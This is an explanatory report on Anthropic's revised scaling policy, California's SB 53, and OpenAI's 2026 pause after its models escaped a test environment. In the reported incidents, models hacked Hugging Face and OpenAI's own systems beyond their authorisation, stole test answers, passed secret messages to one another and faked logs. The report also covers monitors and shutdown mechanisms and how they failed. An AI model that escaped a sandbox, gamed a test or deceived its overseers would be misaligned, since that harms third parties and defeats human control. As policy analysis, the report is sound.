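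After the rewrite, Hubinger said he had only meant that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them or that they would work in practice. He also said that people should now have less confidence in the theory behind RSPs. His reading is possible, since the original complaint was about clarity. But a critic who asks when a company will stop, and is told that the answer is in bold on page two, will naturally take that as an assurance that the company would stop.

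Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at the University of Cambridge, asked when Anthropic had decided that its commitments depended on a favourable environment, and whether it had told its staff. He argued that people need to be able to rely on a commitment when keeping it is hard. He said that Anthropic and its staff had used the policy to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary promises when governments were more willing to consider strict rules. He suspected that it had also helped attract investors, but could not confirm this.

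Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded in reply that much of the first policy's text, and many statements by staff in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments seem far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement that deserved criticism, and included himself among those at fault. He agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment, though he thought talk of not pushing forward the frontier of AI had mattered more. He said he knew of no moment when Anthropic had secretly downgraded its promises. He added that staff could see early discussion of something like the new policy from January 2025, and that the early versions had been so ambiguous that "you could drive a truck through" the gaps.

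Thomas rejected other parts of the complaint. He thought Hubinger's comment was a bad example of a real problem. He also said the early policies were meant to make regulation more likely by showing that if-then rules could work. He declined to discuss fundraising. He wrote that he felt something like grief for the spirit of the first policy but still considered the new one an improvement. He wished critics would spend more time on its contents.

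Not all the critics wanted Anthropic to keep the old promise. Habryka called the old policy obviously unworkable and said that abandoning it was right, given what Anthropic was trying to do. He would have liked the company to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but thought it would be strange to do so only because of the RSP. He still wanted people to hold Anthropic accountable for breaking its word. Mowshowitz took a similar view, thanking Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep the promise but arguing that it should still face the consequences.

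Mowshowitz also disputed that the new policy was a natural development of the old one. The old escape clause would have let Anthropic follow a reckless competitor past a threshold, whereas under the new policy it could cross the threshold first. The 2023 policy supports him, because in it Anthropic said it expected most changes to be incremental and mentioned substantial loosening only for extreme emergencies. Anthropic was entitled to change its policy, but people who relied on that text had good reason to expect no change this large in ordinary conditions.

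Anthropic's leaders played down the change. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said he didn't think the company was making "any kind of U-turn" and that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models. Sam Bowman, a researcher there, admitted that "we misjudged what the environment would look like at this point". Critics answered that the company had helped to create that environment. One reader told Karnofsky that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly dismissed the idea of a pause and could not now treat the lack of political will as outside the company's control.

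GovAI researchers had mixed views of the rewrite. They reacted badly at first, mainly because removing the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought it better for the company to be honest about this than to keep a promise it would not carry out. Keeping the promise and using the escape clause when necessary would have rewarded Anthropic for arguing that its own contribution to the danger was small.

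They still thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing very capable models. They added that if no company could act alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. They also pointed out that it was unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet the commitments it retained.

### What the change cost Anthropic

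Removing the pause commitment brought Anthropic bad publicity. According to Mowshowitz, almost all mainstream coverage described the company as abandoning or walking back its core safety promises. TIME reported that Anthropic was "dropping the central pledge of its flagship safety policy", and The Wall Street Journal linked the change to competition.

Anthropic also lost trust among people who follow AI safety closely. GovAI reported that some people had become less confident in the company's commitments. Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic should now say it is "intending" to do things instead of "committed" to them, and Habryka objected when Thomas used the word "committed" about the new policy. This loss of trust could matter because Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend partly on what its competitors do, and competitors have less reason to hold back if they doubt that Anthropic would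 keep its promises. But some of the harshest critics already had little trust in the company. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of stopping AI development, said that he had never believed in the RSP.

It is uncertain whether Anthropic lost any staff, recruits or revenue because of the change. Neither Mowshowitz nor GovAI quantifies such losses, and Thomas and Bowman, who both work at Anthropic, defended the new policy. Ó hÉigeartaigh's point about recruitment gives some reason to expect losses, since people who joined because of the pause commitment had lost part of what attracted them. However, to replace it, they would have had to find an employer with a firmer promise.

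The Pentagon dispute makes any effect on customers or officials very hard to isolate. Claude became the most popular iPhone app in the United States four days after Anthropic removed the pause commitment, as users rewarded the company for keeping a different promise. If the removal drove some users away, the new arrivals would have hidden the loss. The federal officials who punished Anthropic that week wanted it to have fewer restrictions, so they were unlikely to penalise it for dropping one. The removal also gave state regulators less to act on than it might have, because Anthropic addresses laws such as California's SB 53 partly through a separate compliance document.

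Outside criticism changed some of the wording. Anthropic said it added the April statement, about remaining free to pause, after readers pointed out that the new policy was unclear. But the company also said the addition did not significantly change the policy, and it did not restore the commitment.

Under the earlier model, Anthropic had little to lose by revising its commitment. The known consequences were critical headlines and the distrust of a fairly small group of experts, while keeping the commitment might have meant years without a new AI model. Much greater anger would probably not have changed the result.

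The anger may also have made companies less willing to make future promises. Mowshowitz observed that the prospect of people getting angry was what was supposed to enforce the commitment. Yet one of his readers complained that safety advocates were punishing Anthropic for breaking its promises more than they punished OpenAI for, in the reader's view, laughing at the idea of safety. A company that sees this has a reason to promise less. Karnofsky wrote that if he had expected people to treat later changes as dishonourable, he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy.

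## The complaint against OpenAI under California's AI safety law

Since January 2026, a large AI company that breaks its own safety framework can also be violating California law. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires such companies to publish a framework and follow it, though they write the framework themselves and can change it. In February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required, and the dispute was about what the framework's wording meant.

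### What the law requires

The statute's main duties fall on "large frontier developers". According to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The law requires a developer's framework to describe its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment, and the risks of internal deployment, but it doesn't set the thresholds or specify the safeguards. It covers only catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying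 out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. OpenAI's 2023 compute promise and Google's promise not to build weapons would probably fall outside these rules.

A company that breaches its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The law also prohibits the company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework. It excuses such statements if they were reasonable and made in good faith, but has no similar exception for failing to follow the framework. A company that sincerely misread its framework could therefore still owe a penalty.

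Revision remains legal. After a material change, the company has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. (Anthropic's own policy is stricter, since it requires publication by the day a change takes effect.)

The fine is small for companies of this size. In the earlier invented example, a company expected to lose $200 million by reinterpreting its promise, because it had a 40% chance of losing $500 million. Adding a $1 million fine to the $500 million would raise the expected loss to only $200.4 million. A court ruling could matter more, because it would settle whose reading was right. If the prospect of a ruling made critics much more likely to win, the company would revise its promise instead of reinterpreting it, as in the example. Legal enforcement might therefore make companies more open about dropping promises without making them keep more.

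### Who can report a violation

SB 53 also protects employees who report a violation if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. A company that fails to follow its framework violates the law, so these employees can now report a broken safety promise as illegal conduct. In 2024, the signatories of the open letter on the right to warn complained that ordinary whistleblower protections did little for people reporting risks that no law yet covered.

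An employee who suffers retaliation for making a report can sue. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

These protections don't extend to disclosures to the press, which the open letter's signatories wanted to allow as a last resort. They also leave out engineers who help build new models but have no responsibility for these risks. These engineers would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

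### Two readings of OpenAI's framework

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. Sam Altman said it was the company's first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

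OpenAI replied that it hadn't needed the safeguards because the framework required them only for a model that combined High cybersecurity abilities with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report released with the model.

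The Midas Project objected that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked this autonomy, because an older, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous rules before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

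OpenAI reinterpreted its framework without revising it, and was still using the April 2025 text in September 2026. Its reading has some logic, because a model that can work alone for a long time has more opportunity to do harm unnoticed. But OpenAI could have amended the framework to say so, and SB 53 would have given it 30 days to publish the change.

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of companies, according to Nolan. A company can choose its own plan and change it when necessary, so long as it follows the plan and describes it honestly.

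### What the attorney general has done since

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, does not appear to have taken any public action over GPT-5.3-Codex. His office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation. A week later, Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that Bonta was setting up an AI accountability programme, so the office may not yet have had much expertise.

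Bonta has since sued OpenAI over a different matter. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta opened an investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). He filed the lawsuit on 16 November.

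The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control over its experiments when it had "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and had ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about.

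OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). A court has not yet decided whether the state's allegations are true.

SB 53 provides only a fine for breaking a framework, but Bonta is also using the older laws to seek damages and a court order against risky activities. Such an order could cost OpenAI much more than a $1 million penalty if it delayed the company's research. The suit's civil penalties are $2,500 per violation, according to Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*, so their total depends on how the court counts violations.

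Bonta may also be able to rely on a contract. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a report by Politico, says that OpenAI made binding security commitments when Bonta cleared its corporate restructuring in 2025, including a commitment to have an internal committee review the safety of each model. OpenAI can't change an agreement of this kind on its own, as it can its own framework.

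Advocacy groups can't seek penalties under SB 53, but four of them have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they ask for a court order and argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent their AI from causing harm.

### Why OpenAI did not have to report the July breakout

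SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, said the July breakout "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

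The law defines four kinds of incident:

| Incident | Why the breakout might not qualify |
| --- | --- |
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their theft or alteration, causing death or injury | No known deaths or injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No known harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but with no known deaths or injuries |
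| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | The law excludes tests designed to elicit this behaviour |

The last of these is open to argument. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. According to Mission Local, METR later found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. If that deception also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, OpenAI might have had to report the incident.

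METR published its findings in late August, after Snow had given the state's view. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The public can't easily find out, because the law exempts incident reports and employees' disclosures from California's public records act. The state won't start publishing anonymised summaries until 2027.

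The law gives the public even less information about internal deployment. A developer must publish a report on a new model when it makes the model available to outsiders. If it uses the model only for its own research, it sends the state confidential summaries of any catastrophic risk assessments, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. A company could automate much of its research before the law required it to tell the public anything about the models involved.

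Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED after the breakout that SB 53 was still a strong law. But he also told Mission Local that an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down.

### Why OpenAI asked for a stronger law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that developers would have to monitor these models for behavior that could bypass a third party's security and compromise confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. It had opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it.

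OpenAI said it wanted to raise safety standards across the industry. It also had a commercial reason to want this. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its new precautions had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". If rivals had to take the same precautions, OpenAI would gain less by abandoning its own, which makes G smaller in the earlier model. OpenAI could therefore be acting in its own interest and still make its promises easier to keep.

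Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could form a "moat" protecting established companies from smaller ones, but accepted that the new protections might be necessary anyway. OpenAI had made a similar point about costs to Newsom in 2025, when it wanted fewer state rules: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

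The burden on small rivals would depend on which companies the change covered. If California applied the new duties only to large frontier developers, companies with revenue below $500 million would be exempt. The duties would cover more companies if they applied to anyone who trains a model above the computing threshold, as the incident reporting requirement already does.

Calvin welcomed the request because the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to policymakers. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider suggested more cynically that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, and The Next Web reported that it was unclear whether lawmakers could act in time.

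OpenAI seems to have changed its position partly in response to the hack, which became public in July. A public failure may therefore have influenced its lobbying even though SB 53 imposed no penalty.

### New York, the European Union and Congress

New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million. OpenAI has backed the New York law and a similar one in Illinois, both stricter than California's, according to The Next Web.

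The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its most serious risks acceptable. They choose their own criteria but must explain them to the EU's AI Office, so they are less free to lower their standards than in California. The European Commission was due to gain the power in August 2026 to fine general-purpose AI developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover under the Act.

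US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover more people than SB 53 because it would also protect people whose jobs do not involve safety. Congress does not appear to have passed it.

### Whether enforceable promises become weaker

SB 53 gives companies some reason to promise less, because it penalises them for breaking an ambitious framework but not for publishing a modest one and keeping to it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development, according to KQED. Anthropic removed its pause commitment less than two months after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic also addresses such laws partly through a separate compliance document, which would let it keep its more ambitious goals out of the text the state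 can enforce.

But Holden Karnofsky had begun pushing for Anthropic's rewrite seven months before Newsom signed SB 53, and gave other reasons for it. Competition could have led companies to weaken their promises even without the law. OpenAI's framework also counts against the theory, because in September 2026 it still contained the promise to halt development at the Critical threshold. If OpenAI feared having to obey this promise, it could have removed it. Perhaps a $1 million fine is too small to affect what companies promise, in which case it probably does little to make them keep their promises. The next version of OpenAI's framework should provide better evidence.

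Lawsuits under general laws may do more to discourage companies from speaking openly. The advocacy groups' complaint quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". It also cites a warning in Anthropic's share-sale prospectus that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. California's own suit cites OpenAI's assurances about its safeguards as evidence against the company. *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, by Kumayama, Levi and colleagues, had already pointed out that false-advertising law might apply to published frameworks. After these cases, a company's lawyers might reasonably advise it to say less about both the dangers of AI and its own precautions.

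SB 53 somewhat limits what a company can gain from a weak framework, because the framework must address all ten subjects the law lists and the company can't make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Lawmakers could reduce that gain further by setting minimum safeguards, but they would then have to decide what those safeguards should be, which SB 53 leaves to the companies.

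## OpenAI's partial pause in August 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI found that its next model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity, the level at which OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework to "halt further development" until it has specified suitable safeguards. No AI company had come closer to having to apply a written promise to halt. Anthropic had removed its own pause commitment six months earlier, before any model had tested it. OpenAI stopped some of its work on Astra, continued the rest under tighter security, and released the model on 3 September.

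### The breach and the experts' claim

In the week of 20 July, OpenAI revealed that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had only just launched, and a stronger model that it had not yet released had left a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The models were taking a cybersecurity test and stole the answers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced their safeguards to measure their full abilities, and that nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, adds that they hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

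Under the framework, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

On 25 July, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) quoted several experts who thought OpenAI's models had reached the Critical threshold. Nathan Calvin of Encode said it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model met the criteria, and asked whether OpenAI would have Critical-level safeguards before going further. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

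Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project agreed on a plain reading, but thought the point could be disputed because the flaws the models exploited might not have covered "all severity levels". The second route to Critical does not have that condition, but OpenAI could still have argued that Hugging Face was not a hardened target or that the attack was not novel. The experts could rely only on the company's short account.

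OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the threshold. A spokesperson said the company was conducting a review of the incident with outside advisers, overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee, and would publish a technical report. In September, OpenAI said Astra was the first model it was designating Critical, so it had evidently not given that label to the unreleased model involved in the July breach.

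Johnston also returned to the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, a model OpenAI had said lacked long-range autonomy. The July models had reportedly worked on their own for days. "So where are the safeguards now?" Johnston asked. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools.

### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

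OpenAI imposed its first restrictions immediately after the breach. It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way of executing code, then decided case by case what else could resume. In the first week of August, Michael Dalton of OpenAI's technical staff told the Black Hat security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

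On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and said that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI paused any work involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. Axios wrote in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that this might be the first public example of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically over its hacking abilities.

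On 18 August, OpenAI gave a fuller account of what it had stopped:

- It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards for doing them well.
- Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller ones.
- A "significant number" of Astra workloads would stay paused until OpenAI had moved them into more secure environments. Safety and alignment work would move first.

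Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as did other research and work on products for customers, according to Forlini.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Automated detectors now inspected a model's internal activity as it produced each token (a word or part of a word). They passed anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examined the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff could not show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, they were expected to pause the work.

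This monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covered. This doesn't mean OpenAI was spending a fifth of all its computing power on safety, which it had seemed to promise in 2023.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after announcing that it was on hold. The run was for future versions of Astra, so the company did not need to finish it before releasing the current version. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and said its safeguards were good enough for release, though it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It released GPT-6 Astra two days later, initially restricting the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

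OpenAI supported its decision with a test based on the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the July breach. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. In jailbreak tests, Astra also refused 91.5% of prohibited hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on further filters and monitoring to catch the requests Astra did not refuse.

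### How much of the promise OpenAI kept

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends partly on when the promise took effect. If it took effect on 1 September, when OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical, there was nothing left to halt, because the company announced in the same post as the designation that its safeguards were adequate.

If OpenAI's pledge to "halt further development" took effect on 7 August, the company did less than it had promised, at least in the ordinary sense of those words. A reader would expect work on Astra to stop, but OpenAI stopped only the parts that failed its new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic were taking precautions, "but neither is stopping".

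The earlier date seems to fit the purpose of the promise better. A model can be dangerous before its developer finishes the paperwork, and a company that waits for certainty can keep training while it knows least about the model. OpenAI itself treated 7 August as the date for imposing extra controls.

The literal wording of OpenAI's promise makes a breach hard to prove. The company listed new security measures in its announcement on 7 August, and could argue that it had then *specified* its safeguards, so the duty to halt ended on the day it began. It could then continue any work that met the new requirements. This would be a fairly strained reinterpretation of the promise, since on 18 August OpenAI was still only starting to put some of the requirements into practice.

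| What OpenAI promised | What it did | Did it keep the promise? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To identify models that reach Critical | Disclosed its doubts about Astra within a day and confirmed the finding on 1 September | Yes for Astra, but it gave no clear public ruling on the unreleased model in the July breach |
| To halt further development until it has specified safeguards | Paused some training and any Astra work that was not yet secure | Only partly, if the duty began on 7 August and "halt" has its ordinary meaning |
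| To specify safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Described new isolation, monitoring and alignment measures | Mostly, though it did not add a Critical standard to the framework |
| To reduce the risk of severe harm sufficiently during development | Judged its own safeguards sufficient | Outsiders can't tell |

A firmer judgement is difficult because OpenAI has not disclosed how much of Astra's training it paused, or whether its researchers continued to use Astra in their own work. It also hadn't announced a release date before the finding, so it is hard to say how long the pause delayed the release. If the company had never planned to release Astra before 7 August, the finding delayed the release by less than four weeks.

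The monitoring OpenAI relied on was also in some doubt. Fortune (2026) reported on 3 September that Astra apparently used a more efficient design in which part of its reasoning was not in ordinary language. Safety experts worried that this would make the model harder to supervise, because companies read a model's written reasoning to check that it isn't planning something it shouldn't.

### A second escape and a wider pause

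The safeguards partly failed less than three weeks after Astra's release. On 20 September, a model in training reached the live internet and used a public chatbot, although OpenAI had meant to give it only a stored copy of the web. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reported that monitoring flagged the problem in 15 minutes, but that the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for hours.

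This does not prove that OpenAI was wrong to call its safeguards sufficient, because the framework covers catastrophic harm and a model using a chatbot is very far from that. But OpenAI admitted that its safety case for the run had assumed the model could not reach the internet. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reported that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

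OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause ended on 1 October. It was shorter than the two-week pause in the summer, but it covered much more and was closer to what most people would call halting development. OpenAI did not, however, announce that any further model had reached Critical.

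OpenAI then rebuilt its training environments and had its strongest models look for ways to escape. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from 23 October, describes the escapes they found and the company's return to frontier training with stronger defences. By November, a new system could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. OpenAI also said it had held back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

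### What caused the August pause

The dates suggest that the written promise did not prompt the slowdown. On 18 August, OpenAI described the two-week pause as already complete. If so, the pause began by 4 August, at least two days before the company concluded that Astra might be Critical. Early test results could have worried OpenAI before then, but in September the company wrote that it had paused this training after the Hugging Face incident to make its infrastructure more secure.

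OpenAI executives gave reporters a somewhat different account. Forlini reports that they called the new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" and described them as part of a broader effort to keep security ahead of the models' abilities. Both accounts can be true, since an attack may lead a company to carry out its long-term security plans sooner.

The best explanation for the first restrictions is probably that OpenAI wanted to avoid another breach. Its models had compromised its own research systems as well as other companies', and another escape could have exposed its secrets or ruined expensive experiments. The restrictions applied to any frontier model that could execute code in the research clusters. If OpenAI had only been carrying out its promise about Critical models, it would have had no reason to restrict models that it rated lower. The September pause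 supports this explanation because it also followed an escape.

The promise explains more of what OpenAI did from 7 August. The framework gave staff a definition to test Astra against and a level to report, and OpenAI cited the framework when announcing the stricter controls. Without it, the company might have tightened security without telling the public that Astra was unusually dangerous.

Anthropic provides a rough comparison. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that Anthropic found its models had also breached real-world systems during evaluations. But Anthropic no longer had an unconditional promise to pause, and it said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. This is what we would expect if OpenAI's promise made a difference. However, the incidents may not have been equally serious, and the companies differ in too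 many other ways for this comparison to be conclusive.

Press and expert scrutiny probably affected what OpenAI disclosed more than what it stopped. The Astra announcement came 13 days after Calvin, Johnston and Wildeford publicly asked about the Critical threshold. Journalists were now watching for this finding, so hiding it would have been riskier than before. But OpenAI never gave the experts the ruling they had asked for on the July model. Park reported in Forkast that Sam Altman had also said on a 28 July podcast that OpenAI might need to pace AI development. By then the company was also facing pressure from inside the industry, including a joint letter from staff in July.

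Officials had reasons to welcome a delay, though there is no public sign that they demanded one. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration". The Trump administration was working on a process for evaluating models before release, and some members of Congress wanted an "AI Kill Switch" law. OpenAI may have hoped that visible restraint would give it more influence over these rules. California's subpoena and lawsuit came after the August pause, so they can't have caused it, although the company may have expected legal trouble.

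OpenAI's planned public share sale could have pushed the company toward either a pause or a release. Investors would not want another breach shortly before the sale, but they would also dislike a long delay to the company's best model. A brief pause followed by a release would address both concerns. There is little evidence that this was OpenAI's motive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks, apparently to streamline the company before the sale. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained.

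Whatever mixture of causes led OpenAI to pause, it could do so without abandoning Astra or letting a competitor get a year ahead. The pause took computing power, engineering time and some weeks of delay. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the Hugging Face attack alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The full cost was certainly higher, but OpenAI hasn't published a figure. In terms of the earlier model, G (the gain from escaping the promise) was small enough that OpenAI might have slowed down even if it expected little punishment for carrying on.

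### Evidence that could separate the causes

The most useful evidence would be dated records of who proposed each restriction and why. If OpenAI's security staff asked to hold the largest run before the Astra results came in, the breach was probably the cause. If the Safety Advisory Group recommended it afterwards and cited the Critical threshold, that would suggest the promise had more influence. Drafts of the 7 August announcement might show whether OpenAI had intended to publish its finding before the experts spoke to Nolan.

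California's lawsuit may make some of these records public. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the state accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigations, and a court could order the company to hand over documents it has so far withheld. Outside assessors could also check whether a future pause covers everything OpenAI says it does. OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company, under rules that provide for discussions with employees. They arrived too late to observe the August pause.

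A future case could reveal more than any document about whether the promise influences OpenAI's decisions. If OpenAI paused because its tests showed that a model was Critical, with no recent breach and no journalist asking about it, that would be much better evidence that the promise matters, especially if the pause lasted for months. If OpenAI paused only after escapes, its own security would be the more likely motive.

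### The framework OpenAI has yet to rewrite

On 18 August, OpenAI also said that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework, but it does not appear to have published a new version. The promise to halt therefore still stands, and OpenAI has not said publicly whether it will keep it. The company was still using the framework's levels in November, when it rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes. High is one level below the level at which OpenAI promises to halt over automated research.

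OpenAI's later publications suggest what could replace or supplement the promise. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote that a company should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It would like this to become a full safety case, but called that an "aspirational north star". By November, models and their safeguards had to pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and again before public release.

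Such a rule would be stricter than the current promise in that OpenAI would have to justify every large run in advance, whereas it now has to halt only after finding that a model is Critical. The September incident also supports such a rule, because a model got past its restrictions without any announcement of a new capability level.

However, outsiders might find it harder to tell when the company should stop. In July, Calvin could quote a published threshold, compare it with what the models had done, and ask why development was continuing. Critics can't do this with an internal safety case unless OpenAI publishes it. OpenAI could avoid this problem by requiring safety cases and retaining the promise to halt, preferably stating clearly whether "cannot rule out" is enough to trigger a halt and which work must stop.

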